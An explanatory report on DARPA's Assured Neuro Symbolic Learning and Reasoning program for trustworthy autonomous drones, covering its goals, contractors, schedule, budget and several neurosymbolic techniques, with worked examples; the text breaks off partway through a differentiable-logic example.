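# DARPA's Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning (ANSR) program and hybrid AI for trustworthy autonomy

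## What problem was ANSR meant to solve?

Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning (ANSR) is a research program of the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds long-range research for the US military. DARPA opened the program in June 2022 with a call for proposals, the Information Innovation Office's *Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning (ANSR)* (2022). The program concerns autonomous systems, which are drones, vehicles and other machines that pursue a goal with little or no human supervision. It is based on the hypothesis that these machines become easier to trust when their designers combine neural networks with symbolic reasoning. Engineers call the result a neurosymbolic, or hybrid, system. Hitzler, Eberhart and colleagues write in *Neuro-symbolic approaches in artificial intelligence* (2022) that such combinations have a long history but remained a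 niche until recent advances in machine learning revived interest in them.

### The basic concepts

The operator of a small camera drone might want it to search a few residential streets for a particular grey van, keep at least two metres from every obstacle, stay out of the airspace over a school, and return before the battery runs out.

To find the van, the drone has to turn pixels into a description such as "van, forty metres ahead". Engineers normally use a neural network for this, a model whose behaviour depends on numerical weights learned from data. As Sotoudeh and Thakur (2021) describe in *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, the network consists of layers of nodes. Each node takes a weighted sum of the values in the previous layer and passes the result through a simple non-linear function. A common choice, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged.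 Layer i therefore computes v⁽ⁱ⁾ = σ(W⁽ⁱ⁾v⁽ⁱ⁻¹⁾), where v is a list of values, W a table of weights and σ the non-linear function. Training adjusts the weights over many labelled examples until the outputs mostly match the labels. SqueezeNet, a fairly small image-recognition network, has 727,626 parameters, and no one could work out which images it would classify as a van by inspecting them.

Engineers put up with this because the alternative is worse. According to Vanderbilt University's *Assurance-based Learning-enabled Cyber-Physical Systems (ALC)* project, designing a correct algorithm for every situation a vehicle may meet is very hard, so developers collect data and train a general-purpose component instead, but the data cannot cover every situation either.

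Symbolic reasoning means computing with explicit rules, facts, programs or equations that a person can read. The drone might have a rule to fly home at 25% battery, a chart of its possible states (searching, inspecting, returning) and the events that switch it between them, and equations of motion that give its stopping distance. An engineer can inspect these and often prove things about them.

Such a proof needs a specification, a precise statement of what the system must or must not do. *Semantic Adversarial Deep Learning* (Dreossi, Jha and Seshia, 2018) gives the example G₀,ₜ(‖x_ego − x_obs‖ ≥ 2) for a car with automatic brakes. It means that the car must stay at least two metres from the obstacle at every moment from 0 to T. The same formula would also work for the drone. Nobody has a comparable formula for "this picture contains a van", and checking the network on every possible picture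 is infeasible, since there are 256^1,800,000 possible colour images of 1000 by 600 pixels.

Assurance is justified confidence, backed by evidence, that a system will behave as required. Ordinary testing cannot provide enough assurance. *Assured Autonomy* (Neema, 2017), a slide deck by the man who later became ANSR's first program manager, quotes the RAND Corporation's estimate that road testing would take 11 billion miles, 500 years and $6 billion. Engineers therefore combine tests with proofs and other analysis in an assurance case, a structured argument that links a safety claim to the evidence for it. For the drone, the claim might be that it never hits anything. The evidence could include a proof that the route planner stays two metres away from every obstacle on its map, and test results showing that the network puts the obstacles on the map. The proof supports the claim only to the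 extent that those test results do, because the planner cannot steer around a power line that the network has missed.

DARPA had already worked on this for several years. It announced its Assured Autonomy program in August 2017 (DARPA, 2017). The program aimed at what DARPA's *Assured Autonomy* overview calls continual assurance, in which engineers establish safety provisionally at design time, then keep monitoring and updating the evidence while the system operates. The program produced verification tools, monitors for learned components, recovery strategies and a framework for assurance cases.

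### What DARPA thought was wrong

Learning algorithms and assurance tools had both improved considerably by 2022, but high levels of autonomy were still hard to achieve. DARPA (2022) attributed this to weaknesses in both machine learning, which lacks transparency and robustness, and traditional symbolic systems, which permit assurance but handle real-world uncertainty poorly.

On the learning side, the Information Innovation Office wrote that neural networks do not generalise well, are hard to interpret, and fail under changes in the environment or deliberate tampering. It added that military users are short of data and computing power, operate in unfamiliar places, and need systems they can audit. It also thought the industry's practice of building ever larger models was unsustainable.

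The solicitation's evidence for poor generalisation is weaker than its wording suggests. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht and colleagues built a new test set for ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, by following the original procedure as closely as they could. Classifiers scored 11 to 14% lower on it. But *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020), published two years before DARPA issued the solicitation, traced most of the gap to how Recht's team had matched new photographs to old ones. The team had used the share of annotators who agreed with each label, and had estimated that share from only a handful of people. Some new photographs got high agreement by chance, so they looked as easy as the old ones but were harder. After correction, only about 3.6 points of an 11.7-point drop remained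 unexplained.

Better evidence was available from Sotoudeh and Thakur, who report that SqueezeNet's accuracy falls from 93.6% on ImageNet to 18% on a set of natural photographs that tend to fool classifiers. They also report that the accuracy of a network for reading handwritten digits falls from 96.5% to 20% when artificial fog is added to the images. Fog is much closer to the conditions a drone faces than a fresh sample of ordinary photographs is. So the diagnosis of brittleness seems right, even if the footnote does not establish it.

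The office also called the weakness to adversarial examples, inputs altered slightly to change the answer, theoretically fundamental. *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (Shafahi et al., 2018) proved this only for certain classes of problems. The limits it proved depend on the data and apply to classifiers generally, so a hybrid that had to label the same single images would face them too. A hybrid could do better only by using other information, such as a map or the previous minute of video, which is roughly what DARPA had in mind.

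The office considered hand-written systems better suited to analysis. They use concepts from established theories of the domain, engineers can build them from reusable modules, and formal verification tools work on them. But they handle raw sensor data poorly, and their rules don't cover situations the programmers did not foresee. For example, a drone programmed with the rule that vans stand on roads may have no rule for a van on a trailer. The office cited Cyc, Douglas Lenat's long effort to write down common-sense knowledge by hand. Cyc contains millions of concepts and tens of millions of rules, but the office still judged it inadequate for many real-world tasks.

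### Two complaints about existing assurance methods

Assured Autonomy and similar efforts had made it easier to find defects in learned components, but the defects were still hard to remove. According to the Information Innovation Office, repair "remains limited to retraining", which is not guaranteed to remove the defect or help the network generalise better.

For this it cited *Counterexample-Guided Data Augmentation* (Dreossi, Ghosh and colleagues, 2018), whose results are more encouraging than the complaint. The researchers generated artificial road scenes, collected those in which a car detector failed, added half of these failures to the training data, retrained the detector and repeated the process. The original detector had a precision (the share of its detections that were correct) of 98% on ordinary test scenes and 70% on the first batch of failures. The best retrained version reached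 82% on the half of that batch left out of its training data. A new search then found more scenes, on which the improved detector's precision was only 59%. The first three searches took about 6, 14 and 26 hours, and the researchers abandoned the fourth after more than 50. They took the increasing search time as an informal sign of growing assurance, which is reasonable, although an unfinished search does not prove that no failures remain.

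A related experiment in *Semantic Adversarial Deep Learning* went less well. In a driving simulator, automatic brakes relied on a network that recognised cows on the road with 95% accuracy. Dreossi, Jha and Seshia retrained the network with examples of its failures, but the car still hit the obstacle in the difficult configurations, though at a lower speed.

Retraining was not quite the only option in 2022, however, because Sotoudeh and Thakur had published a repair method with a guarantee the year before. Repair is difficult because changing a weight in a ReLU network alters both the values that the nodes pass on and which nodes are active. The method splits the network into two copies, one that determines which nodes are active and one that computes the values, and changes a single layer of the second copy. The output then varies linearly with the change. In their toy example, the repaired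 output at the input 0.5 is −0.5 − 0.5Δ, where Δ is the change in one weight, so an output between −1 and −0.8 requires a Δ between 0.6 and 1. A linear-programming solver can find the smallest change that satisfies many such conditions together.

The guarantee covers only the inputs that the engineer lists and, for some networks, simple continuous families, such as every degree of fog between a clear picture and a foggy one. Nobody can list, pixel by pixel, every possible image of a white van seen from above. *A Comprehensive Study of Deep Learning Model Fixing Approaches* (You, Mo and colleagues, 2025) later compared 16 repair methods and found that those based on retraining or fine-tuning (a shorter round of extra training) still worked best overall. No method produced the best repairs while also preserving robustness, fairness and previously correct behaviour, and all of this got harder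 as models grew. *WARP* (2026) extends guaranteed repair to the transformer, the architecture behind language models, but only for one layer near the output.

The most favourable recent result comes from *Weight-space programming for auditing clinical decision networks* (2026). A language model edited the weights of medical decision networks directly and removed all 16 flaws the audit had detected, although several edits failed once the networks ran in 16-bit arithmetic. Plain fine-tuning repaired all 18 networks in the experiment in about three seconds per run. Retraining can evidently remove a defect completely when the network is small and someone can state the rule the defect breaks, but a drone's vision network usually meets neither condition.

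DARPA's other complaint was that safety measures used in flight can keep a system from completing its mission. A runtime monitor checks the system as it operates and switches to a simpler, safe behaviour, called the fallback, when something looks wrong. DARPA's *Progressing Towards Assuredly Safer Autonomous Systems* (2020) describes an Assured Autonomy test in which the monitor detected that something had obscured a taxiing aircraft's camera and stopped the aircraft until it could safely continue. This is the right response if it happens once. But a drone with twenty minutes of battery that hovers for thirty seconds in every minute, because tree shadows confuse its network, stays safe but loses half of its search time and does not find the van.

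The office gave no figures for how often fallbacks interrupt real missions, so it was assuming the size of this problem. The problem also does not clearly favor hybrids, because anything that makes perception more reliable, including a better neural network, would reduce fallbacks.

### What "trustworthy" was supposed to mean

The Information Innovation Office defined a system as trustworthy if it meets three conditions:

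- It is robust to "domain-informed and adversarial perturbations". The drone should still find the van in rain, or after somebody has stuck a misleading pattern on its roof.
- An assurance framework supports it, one that creates and analyses different kinds of evidence about safety and risk.
- It is predictable with respect to some specification and to models of "fitness", a word that the office left in quotation marks and did not define.

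This definition doesn't require symbols. An end-to-end network, which maps camera input directly to steering commands, would qualify if someone could produce the evidence. The definition is also in slight tension with the agency's informal idea of trust. Alvaro Velasquez, the program's second manager, repeated that idea in DARPA's *ANSRs to Hard AI Questions* (2023), describing trust as confidence in a system's ability to perform an underspecified task. "Find the grey van" is such a task, but engineers can only prove things about the parts that somebody has written down precisely, such as the two-metre rule.

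The office asked researchers to map out an assured region, the set of situations in which they have shown that the system meets its specification. It wanted this region to be as large as possible, but it did not expect proof to cover everything, so it also asked them to estimate the risk outside it.

### From the diagnosis to the remedy

The office offered two hypotheses for why networks fail in these ways. One is that they cannot take in context and background knowledge. The drone's network, for example, cannot use the facts that vans keep to roads and that solid objects do not vanish. The other is that machine learning treats each set of data as independent of the rest, whereas real-world observations are usually correlated because some underlying mechanism produces them. If the van passes behind a tree, a detector that processes one frame at a time loses it and cannot link it to the van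 that reappears. A system with a model of motion would predict that the van will come out on the other side. *Neurosymbolic AI as an antithesis to scaling laws* (Velasquez, Bhatt and colleagues, including Neema, 2025) makes the same point that a network can fit its training data well without capturing the causes behind them, so it struggles outside the range of those data.

These explanations are plausible, but the office did not test them against alternatives, such as the networks having been trained on too little varied data. The explanations also do not show that symbolic reasoning is the necessary remedy, because some neural networks process whole sequences of frames and use the correlations between them without explicit rules.

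DARPA supported its diagnosis with arguments and citations of mixed quality, but it largely assumed that a hybrid would keep the strengths of neural and symbolic methods without their weaknesses. It pointed to two early results. In one, a system learned to act through small, readable programs and avoided crashes in an unfamiliar environment. In the other, symbolic reasoning corrected a network's estimates of how objects were positioned in a scene, raising accuracy by 30 to 40% in several cases. Both results concern specific applications, and DARPA called its sketch of a training method "notional". Researchers on a team that DARPA later funded write on the page for Vanderbilt University's *Assured Neuro Symbolic Components and Systems (ANSCS)* project that the claimed advantages of neurosymbolic AI "have not been substantiated in convincing, scaled examples".

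The office also expected training to produce representations "grounded in domain-specific symbols", so that the symbol "van" stands for vans. If it sometimes stands for any large grey rectangle, even a flawless proof about how the drone responds to that symbol won't establish how it treats actual vans. The hybrid still needs a learned component to get from pixels to symbols, and that component can be as brittle as an ordinary network.

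The office also assumed that the necessary background knowledge would be available, although it had just used the example of Cyc to explain that nobody can write all of it down. It expected hybrids to learn part of this knowledge, and a search mission does require much less of it than general common sense. A street map, the drone's equations of motion and the rule about the school are easy to supply, but it is hard to list the many reasons why a van might be parked under a tarpaulin in somebody's garden.

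## What did DARPA commission, and how far has the program got?

DARPA asked its contractors to build hybrid AI systems that could carry out an unaided intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance (ISR) mission, and to collect evidence that they would do it safely. The mission was to find out who and what is in an area of a dense, busy city. According to the Information Innovation Office, soldiers currently do this by going there in person or by flying a drone remotely and watching its video. They have to tell fighters from bystanders, work out what the fighters are doing, decide where to look next, and keep the drone hidden and safe, all at the same time. DARPA wanted the drone to do all of this itself once a soldier had chosen the area.

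The drone would produce a common operating picture, a shared and continually updated map of who and what is where. The map would distinguish friendly, hostile and neutral parties and show safe routes. This is much harder than finding a grey van, because a camera can show a van's colour but usually not whether its driver is hostile. The office expected the system to infer such things by combining its observations with other knowledge, such as maps, typical patterns of movement and the rules of engagement.

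The office also wanted the drone to carry an "effects payload", to shorten the time between spotting something and acting on it. In military usage, effects include weapons as well as milder measures such as jamming, and the office did not specify which it meant. A "human on-the-loop" would gate their use. The phrase normally describes somebody who supervises a machine and can intervene, but "gate" suggests that this person must approve each action first. Someone who checks every target may still notice that the system has wrongly labelled a van as hostile, so the safety argument depends much more on the label if the person only supervises. The office asked for strong guarantees of collision avoidance and "mission performance", and correct labelling seems to fall under the second, vaguer heading. DARPA's September 2023 announcement of the winning teams describes a reconnaissance mission and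 does not mention a payload.

### The four technical areas

DARPA divided the work into algorithms, assurance, a platform and evaluation.

Eight organisations won work on algorithms: the University of California, Los Angeles, the University of Central Florida, SRI International, Monash University, Carnegie Mellon University, Vanderbilt University, the University of California, Berkeley, and Collins Aerospace. The office wanted hybrids for perception, planning and control, and architectures in which many of them could work together. It listed three research problems in particular:

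- Extracting symbolic knowledge from a trained network. A network may have picked up from its training pictures that delivery vans park in rows near depots, and the system would have to turn this into a rule that other components could use.
- Using context to adjust the network during operation. If the map shows that the drone is over a scrapyard, the network should perhaps interpret a van-shaped object differently.
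- Reasoning over neural and symbolic representations together, going back and forth until the two agree.

The teams took on different parts of the work. Vanderbilt University's project, which Gabor Karsai leads with Xenofon Koutsoukos, covers mission planning and the creation and distribution of the common operating picture. It also aims to define a standard model of a neurosymbolic component, with interfaces that let engineers manage the uncertainty in each component's behaviour when connecting several components. SRI, a non-profit research institute, reports its share of the funding as $5.4 million in *Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning (DARPA)*. It is developing a framework called TrinityNS, which combines logic programming (deriving conclusions from written facts and rules) with generative AI and foundation models, which are large networks trained on broad data and then adapted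 to many tasks.

SRI's choice is a little surprising, since DARPA had criticised the industry's reliance on ever larger models. A hybrid can use a large model for one job and rules for another, so the choice doesn't strictly contradict that criticism. But a drone that depends on a foundation model has to carry the hardware to run it or stay connected to hardware elsewhere.

SRI, Vanderbilt, Berkeley and Collins also won the work on assurance. They were to translate a hybrid into a form that formal analysis tools can handle, then check it against specifications that may change between missions. The assured region was to cover as much as possible of what the drone would meet on its mission.

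The office also asked them to study the trade-off between the specification and the size of this region. Suppose the engineers can prove that the drone stays at least two metres from every obstacle, but only in light wind. They might be able to prove a one-metre rule for stronger winds too. Relaxing the rule enlarges the assured region but makes the guarantee less valuable, so somebody has to decide which guarantee the mission needs.

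Vanderbilt's team intends to generate difficult mission scenarios automatically, combine the resulting evidence in a probabilistic assurance argument, and extend that argument to help manage risk during the mission. It wants to use the generated scenarios both to train components and to produce evidence about them. This is efficient, but the team would need to keep the two sets of scenarios apart, since a component will usually do well on the cases it trained on. Even then, if the generator never produced a van under a tarpaulin, that case would be missing from both the training and the evidence.

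All four organisations on the assurance list are also on the algorithms list. The office allowed bidders to combine these two areas and no others. Combining them makes sense because an algorithm is easier to analyse if its designers planned for analysis from the beginning, but teams may end up assessing their own designs, with an interest in a favourable result. The office had planned at most two assurance awards, and it is unclear whether some of the four organisations share an award or DARPA made more awards than planned.

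The company Systems & Technology Research (STR) won the platform work. DARPA required a platform with basic autonomous navigation software, in one version for simulation and another for live experiments. STR also has to write the challenge problems and supply the algorithm teams with data and background knowledge.

That last duty means that, within the program, a contractor supplies the hybrids' knowledge. This is reasonable for an experiment, but the same contractor also writes the problems, so the knowledge is likely to suit them unusually well. A good result would therefore be weaker evidence that the hybrids would work for a unit that has to prepare the drone for an unfamiliar city in two days. The office did ask for systems that could adapt to different urban environments, which would partly test this.

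The Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory won the evaluation work. The office wanted the evaluator to act as a red team, a group that attacks a system to find its weaknesses. Here the red team attacks the assurance claims as well as the drone. If a team claims that its planner is safe in a certain region, the laboratory should look for a situation inside that region in which the planner fails, because only a failure there would refute the claim. The laboratory also builds the benchmarks, chooses the baselines and refines the program's metrics.

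This was probably the most important structural decision DARPA made, because the people who build the hybrids don't make the final judgment on whether the hybrids work. But the office planned only one award in this area, which gives one institution a lot of influence over the result. If the evaluator picks weak baselines or mild attacks, hybrids will look better than they are.

### The schedule

The Information Innovation Office planned three phases and told bidders to assume a start date of 5 January 2023 in their budgets. The following calendar is based on that date.

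| Phase | Length | Planned dates | Aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 months | January 2023 to July 2024 | Prototype algorithms and test separate parts of the mission in simulation |
| 2 | 15 months | July 2024 to October 2025 | Connect the parts and perform the whole mission |
| 3 | 15 months | October 2025 to January 2027 | Perform the mission in live exercises at military sites and prepare the technology for users |

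In Phase 1 the office split the mission into three threads and simplified each one. In the first, the system had to make safe decisions about where to fly, but the experimenters would assume perfect perception, so the planner would always be given the location of everything. In the second, the system had to recognise activities and understand the situation while a human guided the drone's movements. In the third, it had to build and analyse the common operating picture with both perfect perception and human guidance.

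Starting this way makes sense because engineers can see which component caused a failure. But success in the first or third thread would be weak evidence for ANSR's hypothesis, because they assume perfect perception, which removes the step from pixels to symbols. Only the second thread tests perception, and in that thread a human keeps the drone out of danger.

Components can also make each other's errors worse. If the network misclassifies a skip as a van, the planner may send the drone down the wrong street, where it gets poor views of everything else. The program could not observe this until Phase 2, when the system would have to perceive, decide and move without help. Planned measures for that phase included the completeness, accuracy and timeliness of the common operating picture, how efficiently the drone scanned the area, how much human effort it needed, and how long it took to get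 from detection to effects. The office also wanted to measure "assurance validity", presumably whether the claims in the assurance case held up.

Phase 3 would repeat the whole mission in live exercises, with reviews afterwards and feedback from soldiers. Soldiers might notice problems that the other metrics miss, such as a map that is accurate but too cluttered to use.

### The targets

In its metrics, the office set targets of an order-of-magnitude improvement over current baselines and a performance loss below 5% when evaluators change what happens in a scenario.

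For the first target, the baseline was a remotely piloted drone with the best available machine learning. The office projected that such a system would recognise 60% of objects in images and video, given a moderate amount of training data. For recognising activities, it cited accuracies of 30 to 40% or less on the 2020 benchmarks of ActivityNet, a collection of videos labelled by activity.

The tenfold target could apply to errors, since accuracy of 60% cannot increase tenfold. Errors would then have to fall from 40% to 4% for objects and from 60 or 70% to 6 or 7% for activities. The target makes more immediate sense for human effort. If one operator now has to watch one drone continuously, a tenfold improvement would let the same operator look after ten.

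Reaching the target would not show that the hybrid's symbolic part caused the improvement. The baseline figures date from 2022 or earlier, and a better neural network could account for much of the gain. A fair test would compare the hybrid with a current network that has the same training data and, where possible, the same map. DARPA's plan allowed for this comparison, since the agency wanted hybrids to outperform purely neural and purely symbolic methods and had the evaluator choose the baselines.

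The second target concerns what the office called semantic variations, which change the content of a scene, such as the types of vehicles or how they move. Fog or altered pixels would change only its appearance. If the system has trained on vans driving along streets, the evaluators might test it on motorcycles or on vans reversing out of alleys. If it normally finds the right vehicle in 90% of missions, and the 5% limit on the drop is a share of normal performance, it must still succeed in more than 85.5% of missions after the change.

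This target is ambitious, given how much neural networks' performance can drop in unfamiliar conditions. But a system can easily meet it without being useful. A drone that finds the van in only 20% of missions would meet it if the evaluators' changes made it no worse. The loss also depends on how large those changes are, which the percentage target does not specify. The target is therefore meaningful only if normal performance is high and the red team tries hard.

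The office wrote that the metrics "may serve as the basis" for deciding whether to continue funding, but it did not present either target as a strict pass mark. It also described measuring trustworthiness as a research problem in its own right.

### The budget

Vincent Carchidi, a defence analyst, took the program's yearly budget from the justification book that DARPA published in June 2025. Forecast International's *Intelligent Partnership in War* gives these figures:

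| Fiscal year | Budget |
|---|---|
| 2023 | $9.62 million |
| 2024 | $14 million |
| 2025 | $19 million |
| 2026 | $4 million (request) |

The total is $46.62 million, a modest amount for new algorithms, new assurance methods, a drone platform and a live exercise. In fiscal 2025, the Pentagon's budget for research, development and testing was $143.3 billion, according to the Department of War's *RDT&E Programs (R-1)* (2026), so ANSR's $19 million was about 0.013% of it.

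Carchidi attributes the drop in fiscal 2026 to the program's move to a different budget heading and, "likely", to its near-completion. The second explanation is his inference, and DARPA has not confirmed it. The move was part of a broader reorganisation. According to HigherGov, a database of government spending, many efforts under the old heading moved to new ones that year. Moving a program doesn't by itself make it cheaper, so the move would explain the drop only if some of ANSR's money appeared under another heading.

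The planned schedule fits fairly well, but not perfectly, with the program being near completion. Fiscal 2026 ran from October 2025 to September 2026, almost exactly the first year of Phase 3. Live exercises with real aircraft would probably be expensive, yet the request for that year was about a fifth of the previous year's budget. DARPA may have funded much of the phase from earlier budgets, since agencies can spend research money after the year for which Congress provides it. It may also have scaled back the live phase or dropped some of the teams. The budget figures alone don't show which happened.

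The Department of War's budget request for fiscal 2027 doesn't show what happens next with ANSR. It lists spending by program element, a heading that can cover many separate programs, so it gives no figure for ANSR.

### Status in late 2026

Sandeep Neema, who conceived the program, left DARPA in September 2022, according to his biography in SoS-VO's *Neurosymbolic Autonomous Agents for Cyber-Defense*. The deadline for proposals had passed less than two months earlier. Alvaro Velasquez had taken over by November, when DARPA (2022) introduced him in a podcast as a new manager who worked on formal language theory and machine learning for sequences of decisions. He still managed the program when DARPA named the teams ten months later. An undated profile, the University of Colorado Boulder's *Alvaro Velasquez*, describes him as a DARPA manager who leads programs on neurosymbolic AI and autonomy,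 but it doesn't name ANSR, so it is uncertain who manages the program now.

DARPA does not seem to have announced which phase the program has reached. On the planned schedule, it would be in the last weeks of Phase 3 in early December 2026. The work may be running later than that, because DARPA named the teams almost nine months after the assumed start. If the work began only then, Phase 3 would have started around June 2026 and would end in September 2027. Either way, the program should be in Phase 3, its live phase, unless DARPA extended an earlier phase or ended the program early. Either is plausible given the small budget request for fiscal 2026.

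No public account has come to light of a live demonstration or of DARPA handing ANSR technology to a military user. This is weak evidence that neither happened, because DARPA had no obligation to publicise an exercise at a military site, and contractors submit their required monthly, quarterly and end-of-phase reports to the government. The teams' published research, including results from simulated missions, is the main public evidence of what the program has achieved.

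The software may also reach users without a formal hand-over. The office required contractors to deliver their source code with documentation, and strongly encouraged them to make it open source. DARPA has continued to fund basic research on the same problem through a separate program, which Grosof (2026) presented to potential bidders in February 2026 in *Compositional Learning-And-Reasoning for AI Complex Systems Engineering (CLARA)*. The program's stated aim is to create new foundations for combining learning and reasoning with high assurance, so DARPA evidently does not think ANSR has finished that work.

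## How are neural learning and symbolic reasoning combined in one system?

Engineers combine neural networks with symbolic reasoning in several ways, which differ mainly in how closely the two parts interact. In the loosest designs, a network passes its results to an ordinary program that has no influence on the network. In the most tightly coupled designs, the network learns through the program's rules, or the system learns the rules as well.

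All of these count as neurosymbolic. *The RAIL Principles for Neurosymbolic AI* (Chiatti, Cochez and colleagues, 2026) even includes the common industrial practice of surrounding a network with hand-written code. By that standard almost every autonomous drone is already a hybrid, so the claim that hybrids are easier to trust means little until somebody specifies the design. DARPA asked for algorithms that "deeply integrate" neural learning and symbolic reasoning, which seems to exclude the loosest designs but still allows many others.

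### A network that feeds a separate program

In the simplest hybrid, the drone's neural network turns each video frame into a list of objects with positions and probabilities. Connecting code discards every object whose probability is below a threshold, say 0.5, and passes the rest to a rule-based program. The program might contain the rules "if there is a grey van within fifty metres, switch from searching to inspecting" and "if anything solid is within two metres, back away".

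Engineers can build, test and replace the parts separately. According to Chiatti and colleagues, industry has refined this pattern over the last decade, largely independently of academic research on neurosymbolic AI, because it constrains an unpredictable component with strict rules. NEUSIS, which Monash University's team built for simulated drone searches, also links separate modules for perception, reasoning and planning.

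The drawback is that the program receives the network's label but not its probability, so it treats an object labeled "van" with probability 0.51 the same as one with probability 0.99. Training also doesn't account for how the program uses the labels. If the network labels the wanted van as a skip, the search fails, whereas labeling a skip as a van only sends the drone on a detour, but ordinary training treats these mistakes as equally bad.

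### A language model that writes the program

A fixed program can only handle requests that its programmers foresaw. *Visual Programming* (Gupta and Kembhavi, 2022) introduced VisProg, in which a language model writes a new program for each request. VisProg gives GPT-3 a few examples of instructions paired with short programs, followed by the new instruction. GPT-3 writes a program in the same style, and the system runs it on the image. Each line may call an existing vision model, an image-processing routine or ordinary Python code. *ViperGPT* (Surís, Menon and Vondrick, 2023) similarly gives a code-writing model a list of available functions, which it combines in Python. Neither system needed extra training.

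Given a request for the grey van nearest to the school, such a system might write:

```
vans = find(image, "van")
grey = [v for v in vans if has_colour(v, "grey")]
answer = nearest(grey, school)
```

Vision models implement `find` and `has_colour`, and the rest is ordinary logic. If the answer is wrong, an engineer can check the intermediate results to see whether the detector missed the van or the colour check rejected it. Later systems offer more tools. *Don't Show Pixels, Show Cues* (2026) lists several of these systems, including Thyme, which can crop or rotate an image and adjust its contrast.

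However, a readable program is not necessarily assured. The language model writes a new program for each request, so a proof about one program doesn't cover the next. Engineers would have to check every program automatically before it runs, or restrict the language model to a small set of safe operations. Chiatti and colleagues also warn that even with correct tools, language models are often unreliable at choosing a tool and combining the results, and an early mistake can spoil every later step.

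### A program that explains the picture

In the designs described so far, the symbolic part uses the vision models' output without checking it. A probabilistic program can check that output against the image and correct it. The scene-perception system 3DP3 does this, and the Information Innovation Office cited it for accuracy 30 to 40% above the baseline.

*3DP3* (Gothoskar, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues, 2021) aims to estimate the positions and orientations of household objects from colour images with depth information. It uses a program that defines which scenes are likely by randomly choosing objects and arranging them, then calculates what a depth camera would record. Objects often rest flat against each other, so the program allows the position of a box, for example, to depend on the table beneath it. For N objects, there are (N+1)^(N−1) possible structures of these dependencies, or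 1,296 for five.

To interpret a real image, the system works backwards from the image to the scene:

1. A neural network called DenseFusion supplies a first guess at each object's pose.
2. The system calculates the depth image that the camera would have recorded if the guess were right, and compares it with the real one.
3. It makes a random change, such as turning a box slightly or assuming that a clamp lies on the box.
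4. It usually keeps the change if the new scene is a more probable explanation of the image. It sometimes keeps a worse one too, so that it doesn't get stuck on a poor explanation.
5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 many times.

A drone could use the same method if its network placed a van a metre above the road. The depth image calculated from that position would not match the real one, and the system would already assign floating vans a low probability, so it would lower its estimate of the van's position.

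The paper's results, which cover 21 objects in real images, support the office's figure only for selected cases. When an estimate has to be within half a centimetre, 3DP3 beats DenseFusion by at least 30 percentage points for four objects: a pudding box (100% against 70%), a bowl (93% against 50%), a pair of scissors (75% against 20%) and a large clamp (68% against 25%). It does worse for three others, by 10 points for a tin of tuna and a coffee tin and by 3 points for a mug. The average gain across all 21 objects, weighted equally, is about 14 points. It falls to about 6 points with a tolerance of one centimetre and disappears at two centimetres.

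The gains are larger on artificial images that the researchers designed to be difficult. When part of the object lay outside the picture, 3DP3 was accurate to within one centimetre in 60 to 100% of cases, depending on the object, compared with 1 to 30% for the DenseFusion network. But when another object partly hid the target, DenseFusion was more accurate at the same tolerance for two of the five objects.

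A version that ignored contact between objects still gained about 11 of the 14 points on the real images. So most of the improvement came from comparing the calculated image with the recorded one, and reasoning about which objects rest on others added only a little.

The office was therefore right that accuracy rose this much "in several cases", but the result is not very close to the drone's problem. In the evaluation, 3DP3 received a list of the objects in the scene, and finding out which objects are present is usually the hard part of a search mission. Half a centimetre also hardly matters for a drone that must stay two metres away from everything. The system ran about 20 times slower than DenseFusion, and its model of the world still allowed solid objects to pass through each other.

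### Rules as a penalty during training

Engineers can also use rules to influence what a network learns. Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues (2018), in *DeepProbLog*, describe several methods that add a penalty for breaking rules to the loss, the measure of error that training tries to reduce:

L = L_data + λ · L_rules

L_data measures how far the network's outputs are from the labels, L_rules measures how badly those outputs break the rules, and λ sets how much weight the rules get.

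Suppose the rule is that vans stand on paved ground. The network gives an object a 0.9 probability of being a van and a 0.2 probability of being on paved ground. If these are independent, the probability that the rule is broken is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. Training changes the weights to reduce this number, by making either "van" less likely or "paved" more likely. Physical laws can be used in the same way as logical rules. Chiatti and colleagues describe networks that are penalized when their predictions violate a differential equation or a conservation law.

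The rules are applied only during training, so the finished network runs as fast as one trained without them, but it may still break them on new images. A stricter method adds a final layer that gives zero probability to any output that breaks a rule. This guarantees that the output follows the rules, but if a rule is wrong, the layer can exclude correct answers. For example, if the rule is that vehicles appear only on roads, a drone with this layer could never report a van parked on a lawn.

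### Differentiable logic

In the methods with a penalty, the network still produces the answer. In differentiable logic, the program produces it, and the network learns through the program. Richards, Yaros and colleagues (2025), in *On the Promise for Assurance of Differentiable Neurosymbolic Reasoning Paradigms*, who tested the robustness of such systems, write the arrangement as

P(M(x)) = y

Here x is the input, M is the network, P is the program and y is the answer. The training examples contain only x and y, so nobody has to label the symbols in between.

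A standard exercise is to add two handwritten digits, each given as an image. The network classifies each digit, and the program adds the two. The training label for a 3 and a 5 is just their sum, "8", so the network has to learn what each digit looks like from many such sums.

An ordinary program would make this difficult because networks learn by gradient descent, which requires knowing how a small change in each weight would change the error. If the network reads two 1s, the program returns 2, and it still returns 2 after a small change in the network's probabilities, so the output doesn't show which way to adjust the weights. One solution, REINFORCE, draws digits at random according to the network's probabilities, runs the program, and rewards the network when the answer is right. It works with any program, but Richards and colleagues note that it provides a weaker learning signal.

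In differentiable logic, the program calculates the probability of each answer, which does change smoothly. Suppose that the digits can only be 0, 1 or 2, and that the network gives these probabilities:

| Value | First image | Second image |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

There are three ways to get a sum of 2. Each is called a proof, because it is a set of facts from which the answer follows:

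- 0 + 2 has probability 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21.
- 1 + 1 has probability 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12.
- 2 + 0 has probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01.

The probability of a sum of 2 is therefore 0.34. The same calculation gives 0.07 for a sum of 0, 0.44 for 1, 0.12 for 3 and 0.03 for 4, so at this point the system would answer 1.

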